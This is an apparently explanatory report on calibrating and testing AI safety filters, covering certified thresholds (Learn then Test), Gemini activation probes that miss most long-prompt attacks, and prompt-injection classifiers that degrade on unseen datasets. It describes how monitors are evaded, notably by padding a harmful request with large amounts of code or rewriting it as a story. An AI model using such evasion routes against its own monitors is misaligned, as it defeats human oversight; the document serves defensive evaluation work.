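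*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says the method controls risk regardless of the original model's quality or the data's distribution. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor classifier, but the method may then certify a policy with many false alarms or no policy at all. Like the umbrella algorithm, the method still needs independent attacks from the same source as those the policy will face.

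The developers also have to test the complete policy. *CARE*, the safety layer for medical summaries, shows a clinician a sentence from the source document if the sentence is important and probably missing from the summary, with a separate threshold for each condition. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated threshold for the other condition, the average share of omissions not shown to clinicians ranged from 18.8% to 49.8% on five datasets, against a limit of 15%. A cascade can fail in the same way if a second classifier can release inputs that the first one flagged, because a certificate for the first does not limit the misses of the pair.

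### Three rules for choosing a threshold

Messoudi and Mansar compared Learn then Test with two simpler rules on *System One models*, which return a score for a yes-or-no decision instead of writing text. They tested four commercial models (Jev, GPT-6-Luna, Span-01 and Solar-Decide) and a small open one, Kev, both as released and after further training. For comparison, they included a logistic regression on text embeddings, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard and a commercial model for ranking documents.

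Two of the six datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis, contain harmful and harmless prompts. A third contains attempts to plant instructions in a model's input, and a fourth contains records of AI agents' actions, some of them unsafe. The last two concern search results, where the serious error is to discard a relevant document. Not every model suited every dataset, which left 47 model-dataset pairs. Combining these with six risk budgets between 5% and 50% gave 282 settings.

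The budget limits the false omission rate (for the safety datasets, the share of attacks among allowed inputs), not the miss rate. On WildGuardMix with a 15% budget, Learn then Test chose a threshold for Jev that gave a false omission rate of 12.8% on the test data and accepted 96.8% of benign prompts. Since 44% of the test prompts were attacks, these figures imply that Jev missed about 18% of the attacks.

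The *naive* rule sets the threshold equal to the budget. With a 5% budget, the filter allows every input that scores below 0.05. This would be safe if the scores were accurate probabilities, because each allowed input would then have less than a 5% chance of being an attack. The *empirical* rule considers up to about 200 thresholds. It discards those whose false omission rate on the calibration data exceeds the budget, then keeps the one with the fewest false alarms. The third rule is Learn then Test with fixed-sequence testing and $\delta = 10\%$.

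| Budget | Rule | Settings with a measurable test rate | Over budget on test data | Mean excess, in points | Largest excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Naive | 34 | 67.6% | 14.00 | 73.26 |
| 5% | Empirical | 23 | 82.6% | 1.73 | 5.81 |
| 5% | Learn then Test | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All six | Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| All six | Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| All six | Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 | 3.47 |

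The mean excess includes settings within the budget, which count as zero. Among the settings that exceeded the budget, the excess averaged about 17 points for the naive rule and 2.3 for the empirical rule.

The naive rule fails because the scores it relies on are not accurate probabilities. Selection is not the cause, because the rule does not use the calibration data. Jev's scores differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 3 percentage points on WildGuardMix but 29 on one of the search datasets. The largest excess came from Span-01 on Aegis, where the false omission rate was 78% against a 5% budget. The published figures imply that this rate comes from only 23 allowed inputs, 18 of which were attacks.

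Selection explains only part of the empirical rule's 51.7%. A threshold whose true rate equals the budget would exceed it on about half of all test samples by chance. The results for the 5% budget are harder to explain this way, since 19 of 23 thresholds exceeded it. At a strict budget, a filter allows few inputs, so the observed rate is noisy. It can also fall as the threshold rises, if the next few inputs allowed happen to be benign. The empirical rule picks the passing threshold with the fewest false alarms, so it tends to pick the last one where the observed rate drops within the budget by chance.

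The percentages are less precise than one would expect from 209 settings, because the researchers split each dataset only once and all the models shared that split. With a 15% budget, the empirical rule found a threshold for five models on Aegis, and all five exceeded the budget on the test data. On the dataset of planted instructions, it found one for six models, and all six stayed within the budget. When policies are correlated, one unrepresentative sample misleads the developers about all of them together.

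Learn then Test exceeded the budget in 12 of the 153 settings where it returned a threshold. This fraction can't be compared directly with its 10% violation probability, which applies to true rates, with a refusal to return a threshold counted as no violation. Rates measured on finite test sets can exceed the budget in a few settings even when every true rate is within it.

### When no policy passes

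With a 5% budget, Learn then Test certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairs (21.3%). For the other 37, the system had to fall back on blocking every input or keeping every document. When Learn then Test certifies no threshold, the classifier may be too weak or the developers may have too few examples, and the empirical rule helps to tell which. In 24 of the 37 cases, the empirical rule found no acceptable threshold either, because even on the tuning data, no threshold that let through enough inputs to judge had a false omission rate within the budget. More data of the same kind would be unlikely to help in these cases.

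The value of a refusal is clearer in the remaining 13 cases. The empirical rule returned a threshold for each, and 11 of these thresholds exceeded the budget on the test data. Developers relying on that rule would have had no warning, because all 13 looked acceptable on the calibration data.

The 5% budget was severe for these datasets, in which between 44% and 67% of test examples were attacks or relevant documents. To meet it, a filter had to reduce that share to 5% among the inputs it allowed. In traffic where 1% of inputs are attacks, a filter that allowed everything would meet the budget. Refusing four times out of five on these datasets therefore does not show that Learn then Test is too conservative to use. Nor does the 21.3% show how often it would certify a filter in real traffic, or for a limit on the miss rate.

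Where the method did certify a threshold, the filter often accepted only slightly fewer benign prompts than with the empirical rule. On WildGuardMix with a 15% budget, the method certified a threshold for six models. For five of them, acceptance of benign prompts was between 0.7 and 5 percentage points lower. For the sixth, the released version of Kev, it fell from 63% to 42%.

With less calibration data, Learn then Test can block too much safe activity to be practical. The dataset of agent records provided only 250 calibration examples. With a 10% budget, the further-trained Kev accepted 89% of the safe records under the empirical rule and only 13% under Learn then Test. The empirical threshold exceeded the budget, with a false omission rate of 14.6%, but few operators would want a filter that blocks 87% of safe activity, as Learn then Test did.

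A better classifier can reduce the number of refusals. Messoudi and Mansar trained Kev for another 37 minutes on about 10,000 examples, mostly from the same datasets. After this training, Learn then Test certified a threshold in 31 of Kev's 36 settings, up from 13. In the main experiments of *CARE*, with 86 or more calibration documents, the method certified at least one of 441 pairs of thresholds every time. With the certified pairs, clinicians had to review 1.08 to 2.51 times as many sentences as with the best pair from an ordinary search, which offered no guarantee.

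So the method is usable when the classifier separates the classes well and the developers have enough examples. When the method certifies no policy, they can collect more attacks, improve the classifier or openly accept a looser limit. If they keep loosening the limit on the same data until a policy passes, each attempt needs its own share of $\delta$ because they are selecting again. They can also use half of their attacks to choose a policy by any method and the other half to test only that policy. This test needs no correction for the number of policies considered, but both steps have fewer attacks to work with.

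### Choosing a model for requests of a new kind

These corrections account for luck in a sample but not for attacks from a new source. The choice can become worse when the inputs change, as a related selection problem shows. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studies systems that send each request to whichever of several language models seems safest for it. Evaluations often compare such a system with the single safest model, and some choose that model from the evaluation results, although the operator of a real system has to choose it beforehand.

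Their main dataset, from the HELM Safety benchmark, contains the responses of 44 models to 393 requests in seven categories. A model's harm is the share of requests to which it gave a response that at least one of two automated judges rated harmful. In each trial, they chose one model by its harm on the training requests and another by its harm on the evaluation requests. The difference in harm between the two on the evaluation requests is the *selection cost*. It measures the harm from choosing one model instead of another, not a classifier's miss rate.

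When the requests were split at random, the model chosen on training requests gave an average of 0.26 more harmful responses per 100 evaluation requests than the model chosen with hindsight for pools of two models, and 3.05 more for the full pool of 44. When whole categories were kept out of the training requests, the difference averaged 4.54 for pools of two and 11.27 for all 44.

With random splits, the training and evaluation requests come from the same categories and differ only by chance. The selection penalty still grows with the size of the pool, because a larger pool offers more chances of a lucky result. With new categories, the safest model on the old requests may be a poor choice for the new ones. The full pool always contained a model that gave no harmful responses to the evaluation requests, but it could be identified only in hindsight, and which model it was varied with the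 categories. Bhatti and Vaddina caution against treating the difference between the two penalties as the exact contribution of shift.

The result for 44 models is fragile, because the loss with held-out categories fell from 0.113 to 0.012 when only the GPT-based judge's labels were used. The results for pools of two are firmer. Under one judge, the loss was 0.029 with held-out categories and 0.002 with the other kind of split, and under the other judge it was 0.043 and 0.002. But much of this gap comes from a single category, copyright, and removing it reduced the gap from 0.041 to 0.011.

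The effect also varied between datasets. Bhatti and Vaddina chose seven safety datasets by rules set in advance, and only three met their main statistical criterion. On one dataset, SimpleSafetyTests, the loss from choosing on old data was slightly smaller with held-out categories than with random splits. New kinds of requests can therefore make a choice based on old data much worse, but how much worse depends on whether they change the ranking of the models.

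### Certified thresholds on new robot tasks

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Learn then Test itself to robots in new conditions in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. The models they studied turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They trained a probe to raise an alarm when an attempt at a task is about to fail. Failed attempts correspond to attacks here, and an alarm during a successful attempt is a false alarm.

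They set two requirements for each threshold: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the probe catches by the time they become apparent. Each requirement has its own p-value, and a threshold passes only if the larger of the two is small enough. They tested 181 thresholds in a fixed order from 40 starting points and gave each starting point one fortieth of the 10% violation probability. Using many starting points kept one poor threshold from blocking the whole sequence, but splitting the probability made each test much stricter.

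The main comparison used 14 simulated runs, each with 66 to 90 successful attempts for calibration. Learn then Test certified none of them for a false-alarm target of 10%. By the binomial formula, certification for that target required the probe to raise at most one false alarm during calibration, and none if the run had only 66 successes. For targets between 15% and 50%, the method did not certify four to seven of the runs. These numbers partly reflect the researchers' choice to set each detection requirement at the highest level that Learn then Test could certify in at least half of the runs.

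On new attempts at tasks the probe had already seen, every certified run met both targets. On unseen tasks, 40% to 86% of the certified runs met the false-alarm target, and 57% to 90% met the detection target. The certificates do not cover unseen tasks, which come from a different distribution than the calibration attempts. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends, because they rest on only seven to ten certified runs for each target, and some runs shared unseen tasks.

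They also tried a conformal method, which limits only the average false-alarm rate, and it returned a threshold in every run. For the same targets, it met the false-alarm limit in 57% to 71% of runs on seen tasks and in at most 21% on unseen ones. The comparison gives Learn then Test an advantage, because its percentages leave out the runs in which it certified no threshold.

Its larger margin also helped. For a 15% target, the average false-alarm rate of the certified thresholds almost doubled, from 5.3% on seen tasks to 9.8% on unseen ones, but stayed below the target. The conformal method's rate rose from 14.2%, just within the target, to 25.8%. But a larger margin does not protect against every shift. For a 50% target, the average false-alarm rate of the certified thresholds rose from 31% on seen tasks to 59% on unseen ones.

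## Google's Gemini probes when prompts become long

Longer prompts can make a text filter less reliable, as an unseen task did with the robots' alarms. Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the same threshold, one of these probes missed 9.98% of attacks in short prompts and 87.88% in long ones.

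### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer. The probes take as input the vectors from a layer halfway through Gemini. Gemini already computes these vectors to answer the prompt, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to judge each prompt.

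The probe has to turn many vectors into one score, a step called *pooling*. The simplest design scores each token and takes the average. If $x_j$ is the activation vector of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens and $w$ is a vector of learned weights, the score of this *mean-pooled linear probe* is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

An *attention probe* uses a weighted average, so some tokens can count for more than others. It first passes each $x_j$ through a small neural network to get $y_j$, then computes

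$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

The learned vector $v$ determines a token's score and $q$ determines its weight. A probe can have several such pairs, called *heads*, and add up their results.

### Short prompts for tuning, long prompts for the test

The training data were almost all short. They consisted of 1,928 attacks and 1,206 benign prompts, plus 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The validation data were short attacks and ordinary short benign prompts. According to the main text, only the test data included long prompts, but an appendix also lists some under validation.

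To make the long attacks, the researchers took harmful requests that they had used nowhere else and placed them before, after or among large amounts of code. They made long benign prompts in a similar way from ordinary coding requests. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit, whereas the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. The study gives no results for lengths in between, so it doesn't show at what length the probes start to miss more attacks.

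The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on the validation data. False alarms on ordinary benign traffic have a weight of 50, misses have a weight of 5, and false alarms on benign questions about security have a weight of 2. The validation data contained no examples of that last kind, so the rule came down to minimising

$$\frac{50F + 5M}{55},$$

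where $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $M$ the miss rate. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it catches at least ten more percentage points of attacks for each extra point of false alarms.

This rule sets no hard limit on misses. If attacks are hard to separate from benign traffic, the best threshold by this measure may miss a large share of them. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it because the miss rates were extremely high. The probe they eventually selected missed 16.71% of short attacks with the original weight and 8.58% with the higher one.

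| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short benign | False alarms, long benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
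| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The Gemini models in the table are language models instructed to judge the prompt. They return a decision instead of a score, so they have no threshold to tune.

Chance can't explain why the attention probe missed so many more long attacks than short ones. The reported percentages are consistent with 43 misses in 431 short attacks and 203 in 231 long ones, although the paper lists larger test sets. With those counts, the short attacks alone would give a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the miss rate of about 13% at 95% confidence. The miss rate on long attacks was almost seven times that limit.

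Length is the more likely cause, although the long attacks also used different requests, which might have been harder to recognise. The selected probe caught 97% of the long attacks while flagging only 1.23% of long benign prompts, so the requests themselves can't have been very hard to detect.

The attention probe would miss about 14% of all attacks if 5% of them came in long prompts like these, and about 49% if half did. Attackers control this share, since anyone can paste code around a request.

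### How averaging hides a short request

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 3, all other text scores −1 per token, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the average is $(300 - 200)/300$, or about 0.33, and the mean-pooled probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is

$$-1 + \frac{4 \times 100}{900{,}000} \approx -0.9996.$$

The same code without the request would average −1. To catch the attack, the developers would have to set a threshold within a gap of 0.0004. Real benign prompts differ by much more than that, because one codebase may contain more about passwords and network access than another.

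An attention probe delays this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose each token of the request gets about 148 times the weight of any other token ($e^5$). The request then has 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 1.6% in a prompt of 900,000. For the request to keep half the weight in the longer prompt, each of its tokens would need about 9,000 times the weight of any other token. Training on short prompts does little to push the probe toward such extreme weights.

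*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested the dilution explanation on 15 classifiers that are themselves language models. Chen and colleagues placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 words to about 32,000. The average detection rate fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same length by repeating the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore reduced detection, but dilution reduced it more. The size of the drop varied widely between classifiers. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell from 84% to 69%. Similar variation may explain why Flash Lite missed over half of the long attacks and the larger Flash only 6%, although Chen and colleagues did not test the Gemini models.

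Activations can also change with length even when the harmful content isn't diluted. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a filter that compares the activations of a prompt's last token with those of 100 short stored examples. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, its average AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.554, barely better than guessing. The harmful topic ran throughout these prompts, so dilution is unlikely to be the main cause. Replacing the stored examples with longer ones raised the AUROC to 0.722, which suggests part of the problem was comparing long prompts with short ones.

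### The opposite failure

A probe can avoid dilution by using each head's highest token score instead of an average. Kramár and colleagues call this design MultiMax. With $H$ heads, its score is

$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

Code that follows a harmful request can't lower these maxima, however long it is. But each additional benign token is another chance for a high score. If one benign token in a million scored high enough to trigger the filter, and tokens were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.1% for a benign prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

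The probe with 20 heads caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82.14% of long benign prompts. It flagged only 1.12% of short benign traffic, so the validation data gave little sign of this problem. A test that contained only long attacks would have missed the false alarms entirely.

Moving the threshold can't repair both kinds of error. The attention probe needs a lower threshold to catch long attacks, but it would then flag more short benign prompts. The maximum probe needs a higher threshold to let long benign prompts through, but short attacks have fewer tokens and so fewer chances to reach it. The results with the earlier weighting show the cost. When misses had a weight of 1, the maximum probe flagged 23.40% of long benign prompts instead of 82.14%. It still caught 99% of long attacks, but its misses on short attacks rose from 9.51% to 18.33%, and its misses on short attacks disguised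 with known jailbreak methods rose from 7.61% to 57.39%. (The weighting also affected which trained copy of the probe the researchers picked, so the threshold may not account for the whole change.)

Separate thresholds for short and long prompts might help the maximum probe, because the threshold for long prompts wouldn't affect the detection of short attacks. The developers would need long validation data to set that threshold. Separate thresholds would help the mean-pooled probe much less, because it barely distinguishes a long attack from the same code without the request.

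### Averaging within short windows

The selected probe combines the two kinds of pooling. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. A request of 100 tokens fills many windows completely, no matter how much code surrounds it. A single stray token usually has less effect than it would on a plain maximum, because the probe averages it with its neighbours.

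This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. They selected it after comparing designs on the test sets, so its measured miss rate may be slightly too low by luck, as happened with the best of the twenty filters. Luck could not explain the difference between 88% and 3%, but it could easily change how the leading designs rank.

Windowed pooling is not better for every task. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the maximum of window averages to detect conversations where an AI model's answer could have serious consequences. Attention and mean pooling generally did better on its data, probably because the stakes depended on the whole conversation instead of a few words. But *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that a maximum did better than a mean at detecting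 false statements in long answers. For one model, the maximum's lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUROC when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The instructions and the mix of labels also changed, so length may not explain all of the increase.

A classifier that reads text can use windows too. Chen and colleagues split each long input into segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged the input if the classifier flagged any segment. With the segment size adjusted to the input's length, the average detection rate of six classifiers rose from 65% to 81% on one set of long attacks and from 74% to 100% on another.

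Like a maximum, this rule produces more false positives as the number of segments grows. If a classifier had an independent 1% chance of flagging each benign segment, it would flag 47% of benign inputs with 64 segments. The experiments probably understate this risk, because Chen and colleagues removed any Wikipedia passage that one of their screening classifiers labeled unsafe, and real documents contain such passages. Splitting the text also makes the classifier process more tokens in total.

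### Training on long prompts

An attention probe can handle long prompts if its training data include them. When the researchers trained one on both short and long prompts, its miss rate on long attacks fell to 1.34%, and it wrongly flagged 1.17% of long benign prompts. Training on short prompts alone had not prepared the same design for a million tokens.

Training with long prompts included cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit into the memory of Google's chips, so the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out during training. The extra data also did little to help the probe catch other kinds of attack. It still missed 29.34% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 35.91% for the version trained on short prompts.

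The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It generated about 2,500 probe designs, and the best missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long benign prompts. The researchers trained these designs only on short prompts, but the scores that guided the search included errors on some long prompts. This result is therefore weaker evidence that a design can handle a length it was never tuned for than the selected probe's result is.

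### A cascade with two thresholds

A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. The researchers set a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and an upper threshold $\tau_2$. The cascade allows prompts that score at or below $\tau_1$, flags those at or above $\tau_2$, and sends the rest to Gemini. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier paired probes with language models in a similar way.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a policy that sends every prompt to the language model. They sort the prompts by probe score and gradually let the probe classify more of them, starting with the highest and lowest scores and working inwards. At each step, they extend the probe's range at whichever end adds the least error per language model call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the language model would have got wrong. This produces a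 curve of the lowest error for each number of language model calls.

Some points on the curve require switching at random between two pairs of thresholds, but the point with the lowest error does not. That suits a safety filter, because an attacker could exploit random switching by resending the same prompt until it got through.

The best cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper says in one place that Flash judged 8% of prompts and in another that it judged about 3%. It also reports a cascade that did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars overlap at most points, and the researchers drew the curves by trying thresholds on the test data, so the advantage may be smaller on new prompts.

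A language model can't rescue an attack that the probe has already allowed. The cascade's miss rate is

$$P(s \le \tau_1 \mid \text{attack}) + P(\tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \text{ and the language model misses it} \mid \text{attack}).$$

If 70% of long attacks scored below $\tau_1$, the cascade would miss at least 70% of them, even if its language model were perfect. A cascade built on the mean-pooled probe could easily fail this way. The researchers used the windowed probe instead, but they report the cascade's overall weighted error rather than its miss rate on long attacks.

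### The best of 100 seeds

A probe's training starts from random values set by a number called the *seed*. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the copy with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. Compared with using the copy that ranked in the middle on validation, this reduced the error on the test data by an average of 0.8 percentage points (median 0.3). The choice of design mattered far more. Among the middle-ranked copies, the error was 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe and 2.5% for the best design.

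Choosing by validation error left much better copies unused. The chosen copy of the attention probe had a test error of 3.5%, while the best of the hundred had 1.8%. For a linear probe that takes the maximum of a moving average, the chosen copy was slightly worse than the middle-ranked one. Some of this is luck, since the researchers could identify the best copy only from the test results. But the validation data also contained no long prompts, so two copies could have the same validation error and differ greatly on long attacks. The researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might improve the choice.

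### Rewritten attacks and wide error bars

The selected probe handled length well, but it missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The researchers checked that the rewritten prompts still led to harmful answers, so the probe was not simply letting harmless stories through. Flash missed 20.65% of the same attacks. No design was best on every dataset. Taking a plain maximum at the end instead of window averages reduced the selected probe's misses on these attacks to 22.97% but raised false alarms on benign security questions from 6.71% to 12.75%.

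Gemini rewrote each attack once, without learning from failed attempts. The researchers had tried giving it feedback over several rounds, but that worked no better than repeating the first attempt. They still say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also suspect some test labels are wrong, and they studied only prompts, not Gemini's answers. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

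The study can't determine which of the leading designs is best. The researchers simulated repeatedly training 100 copies of a probe and choosing one. The chosen probe had a lower test error than AlphaEvolve's design in 51% of these comparisons, which is close to chance. The published overall errors also match a weight of 2 for misses instead of the stated 5, so ranking designs by overall error gives misses less weight than intended.

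The probes' error bars reflect the variation between seeds but not the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. If the test had 231 long attacks, the selected probe's 3.03% miss rate came from seven misses, and a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would run from about 1.2% to 6.1%. Flash, AlphaEvolve's design and the probe trained on long prompts all have miss rates on long attacks within that range.

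## Prompt classifiers tested on datasets they never saw

The attacks that Google's attention probe missed were much longer than the examples in its training data. Prompts from different collections also differ in wording, layout and topic, so a classifier can do worse on a new collection even if the length stays the same. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts. Their AUROC was 0.997 on new prompts from datasets used in training but only 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

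### How a random split can make a test too easy

Developers often pool labelled prompts from several sources, shuffle them and set a fifth aside for testing. Shuffling makes the training and test prompts exchangeable, so the test gives a fair estimate of how the classifier will perform on further prompts from the same pool. But future attacks may differ from the pooled prompts much more than those prompts differ from one another.

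Suppose a pool of 1,000 attacks consists of 100 originals, each in ten wordings. After a random split, almost every test attack has another wording of the same original in the training data, and the chance that a given one doesn't is less than one in a million. If a filter catches every rewording of an original it has seen but misses 30% of other attacks, the test will show hardly any misses. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) prevents this by putting each source example and all its paraphrases and disguised versions in the same split.

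Prompts can also carry cues that identify their dataset. Suppose all the attacks come from a contest whose website saved entries in lower case, and all the benign prompts come from a help desk whose customers used capitals normally. A classifier that flags lower-case text will make no errors on the held-out prompts, but it will miss every attack that contains capital letters. Keeping rewordings of an attack in the same split wouldn't reveal this problem, because both splits would still contain attacks from the contest.

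A separately published test can also be too easy if some of its prompts are in the filter's training data. Suppose researchers publish 500 test attacks, and a company unknowingly collects 400 of them from the web to train its filter. If the filter catches all 400 but only 60 of the other 100, it misses 8% of the full test but 40% of the attacks that weren't in its training data.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

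Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and *prompt injections*. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text, such as an email or a software tool's output, that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 for the main test. Six contain only attacks, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

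The main classifier is a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. It applies logistic regression to the final-layer activation vector of the last token in the user's message. Fomin first tested it with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The AUROC was 0.996. Six of the datasets also have official test splits, on which the AUROC was 0.997.

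*Leave-one-dataset-out* testing is stricter. For each of the 17 datasets, Fomin trained a new probe on the other 16 and measured how well it classified prompts from the one left out. The AUROC over the pooled held-out scores was 0.912. The same procedure gave 0.920 for a probe on Gemma-3-27B and 0.845 and 0.829 for probes on two small Qwen models, although all of them scored above 0.99 in cross-validation.

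The change in accuracy varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on its official test split | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Benign business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
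| SafeGuard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

On Mosscap, which contains only attacks, the probe's miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On Enron, which contains only benign emails, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Both comparisons use a threshold of 0.5, and neither is exact because the official test splits and the left-out datasets are different samples.

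When the other attack-only datasets were left out of training, the probe missed 1.1% of InjecAgent, 9.2% of AdvBench, 28.6% of LLMail, 44.2% of a multilingual jailbreak collection and 57.2% of HarmBench. An average of these rates would be of little use for predicting the miss rate on a new dataset. The published 95% confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, treats the 105,000 prompts as independent, so it doesn't reflect how much the result depends on which datasets were chosen.

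Developers also cannot assume that the same datasets will be hard for another model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Even for Llama, taking the activations from the last token of the formatted prompt instead of a few tokens earlier reduced detection on LLMail from 71% to 29% and increased it on HarmBench from 43% to 65%.

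### Traces of the source dataset

Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from the activations the probe uses. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Some cues to the source are easy to find. For example, every Mosscap prompt is an attack and begins with the same instruction to protect a particular password. After a random split, a probe could label all of these prompts correctly by recognising that instruction.

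To find such shortcuts, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts an activation vector into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. A classifier gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. If $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after retraining without dataset $i$, the feature's *retention* is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A low or negative value means the classifier relied on the feature largely because of one dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.3 gives 7 features, and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 28.

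These shortcuts do not explain the fall in AUROC by themselves, and Fomin does not claim that they cause it. When Fomin removed all 14, the average AUROC on left-out datasets that contain both classes fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. The probe's average accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing the directions should have improved accuracy if they carried only information about the source, so they must also help the probe recognise some attacks. This makes dataset cues difficult to remove. Six other standard remedies, including giving more weight to small datasets, changed average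 accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

### Why a small fall in AUROC can mean many more misses

An AUROC of 0.912 still sounds good, but the miss rate depends on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow one of the same width with mean $d$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad M(\tau) = \Phi(\tau - d),$$

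where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUROC of 0.996 corresponds to $d = 3.75$. If the developers set the threshold at 2.11, the filter misses 5% of attacks and flags 1.8% of benign prompts.

If new attacks receive scores low enough to reduce the AUROC to 0.912, their mean score is 1.91, which is below the threshold, and the filter misses 58% of them. The same AUROC could also result from higher scores on benign prompts, in which case the miss rate would stay at 5% and the false-alarm rate would rise to 39%. If all scores fell by as much as the attack scores did in the first case, the filter would again miss 58% of attacks, but the AUROC would stay at its original value.

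*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) keeps new datasets out of threshold tuning as well as training, because developers can't tune a threshold on attacks they haven't seen.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured misses at such a frozen threshold. He tested three small prompt-injection classifiers (one from ProtectAI and two from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family) and an open Qwen model used as a judge. For each, the threshold was set to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one dataset of direct injections, then kept for tests on other kinds of attack. The table gives the results for the judge and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model.

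| Detector | Attacks | AUROC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Direct injections (source of the threshold) | 0.960 | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Judge | Harmful instructions in documents | 0.929 | 46.7% | 0.1% |
| Judge | Task-changing instructions in documents | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |
| Judge | Jailbreaks | 0.961 | 8.1% | 8.8% |
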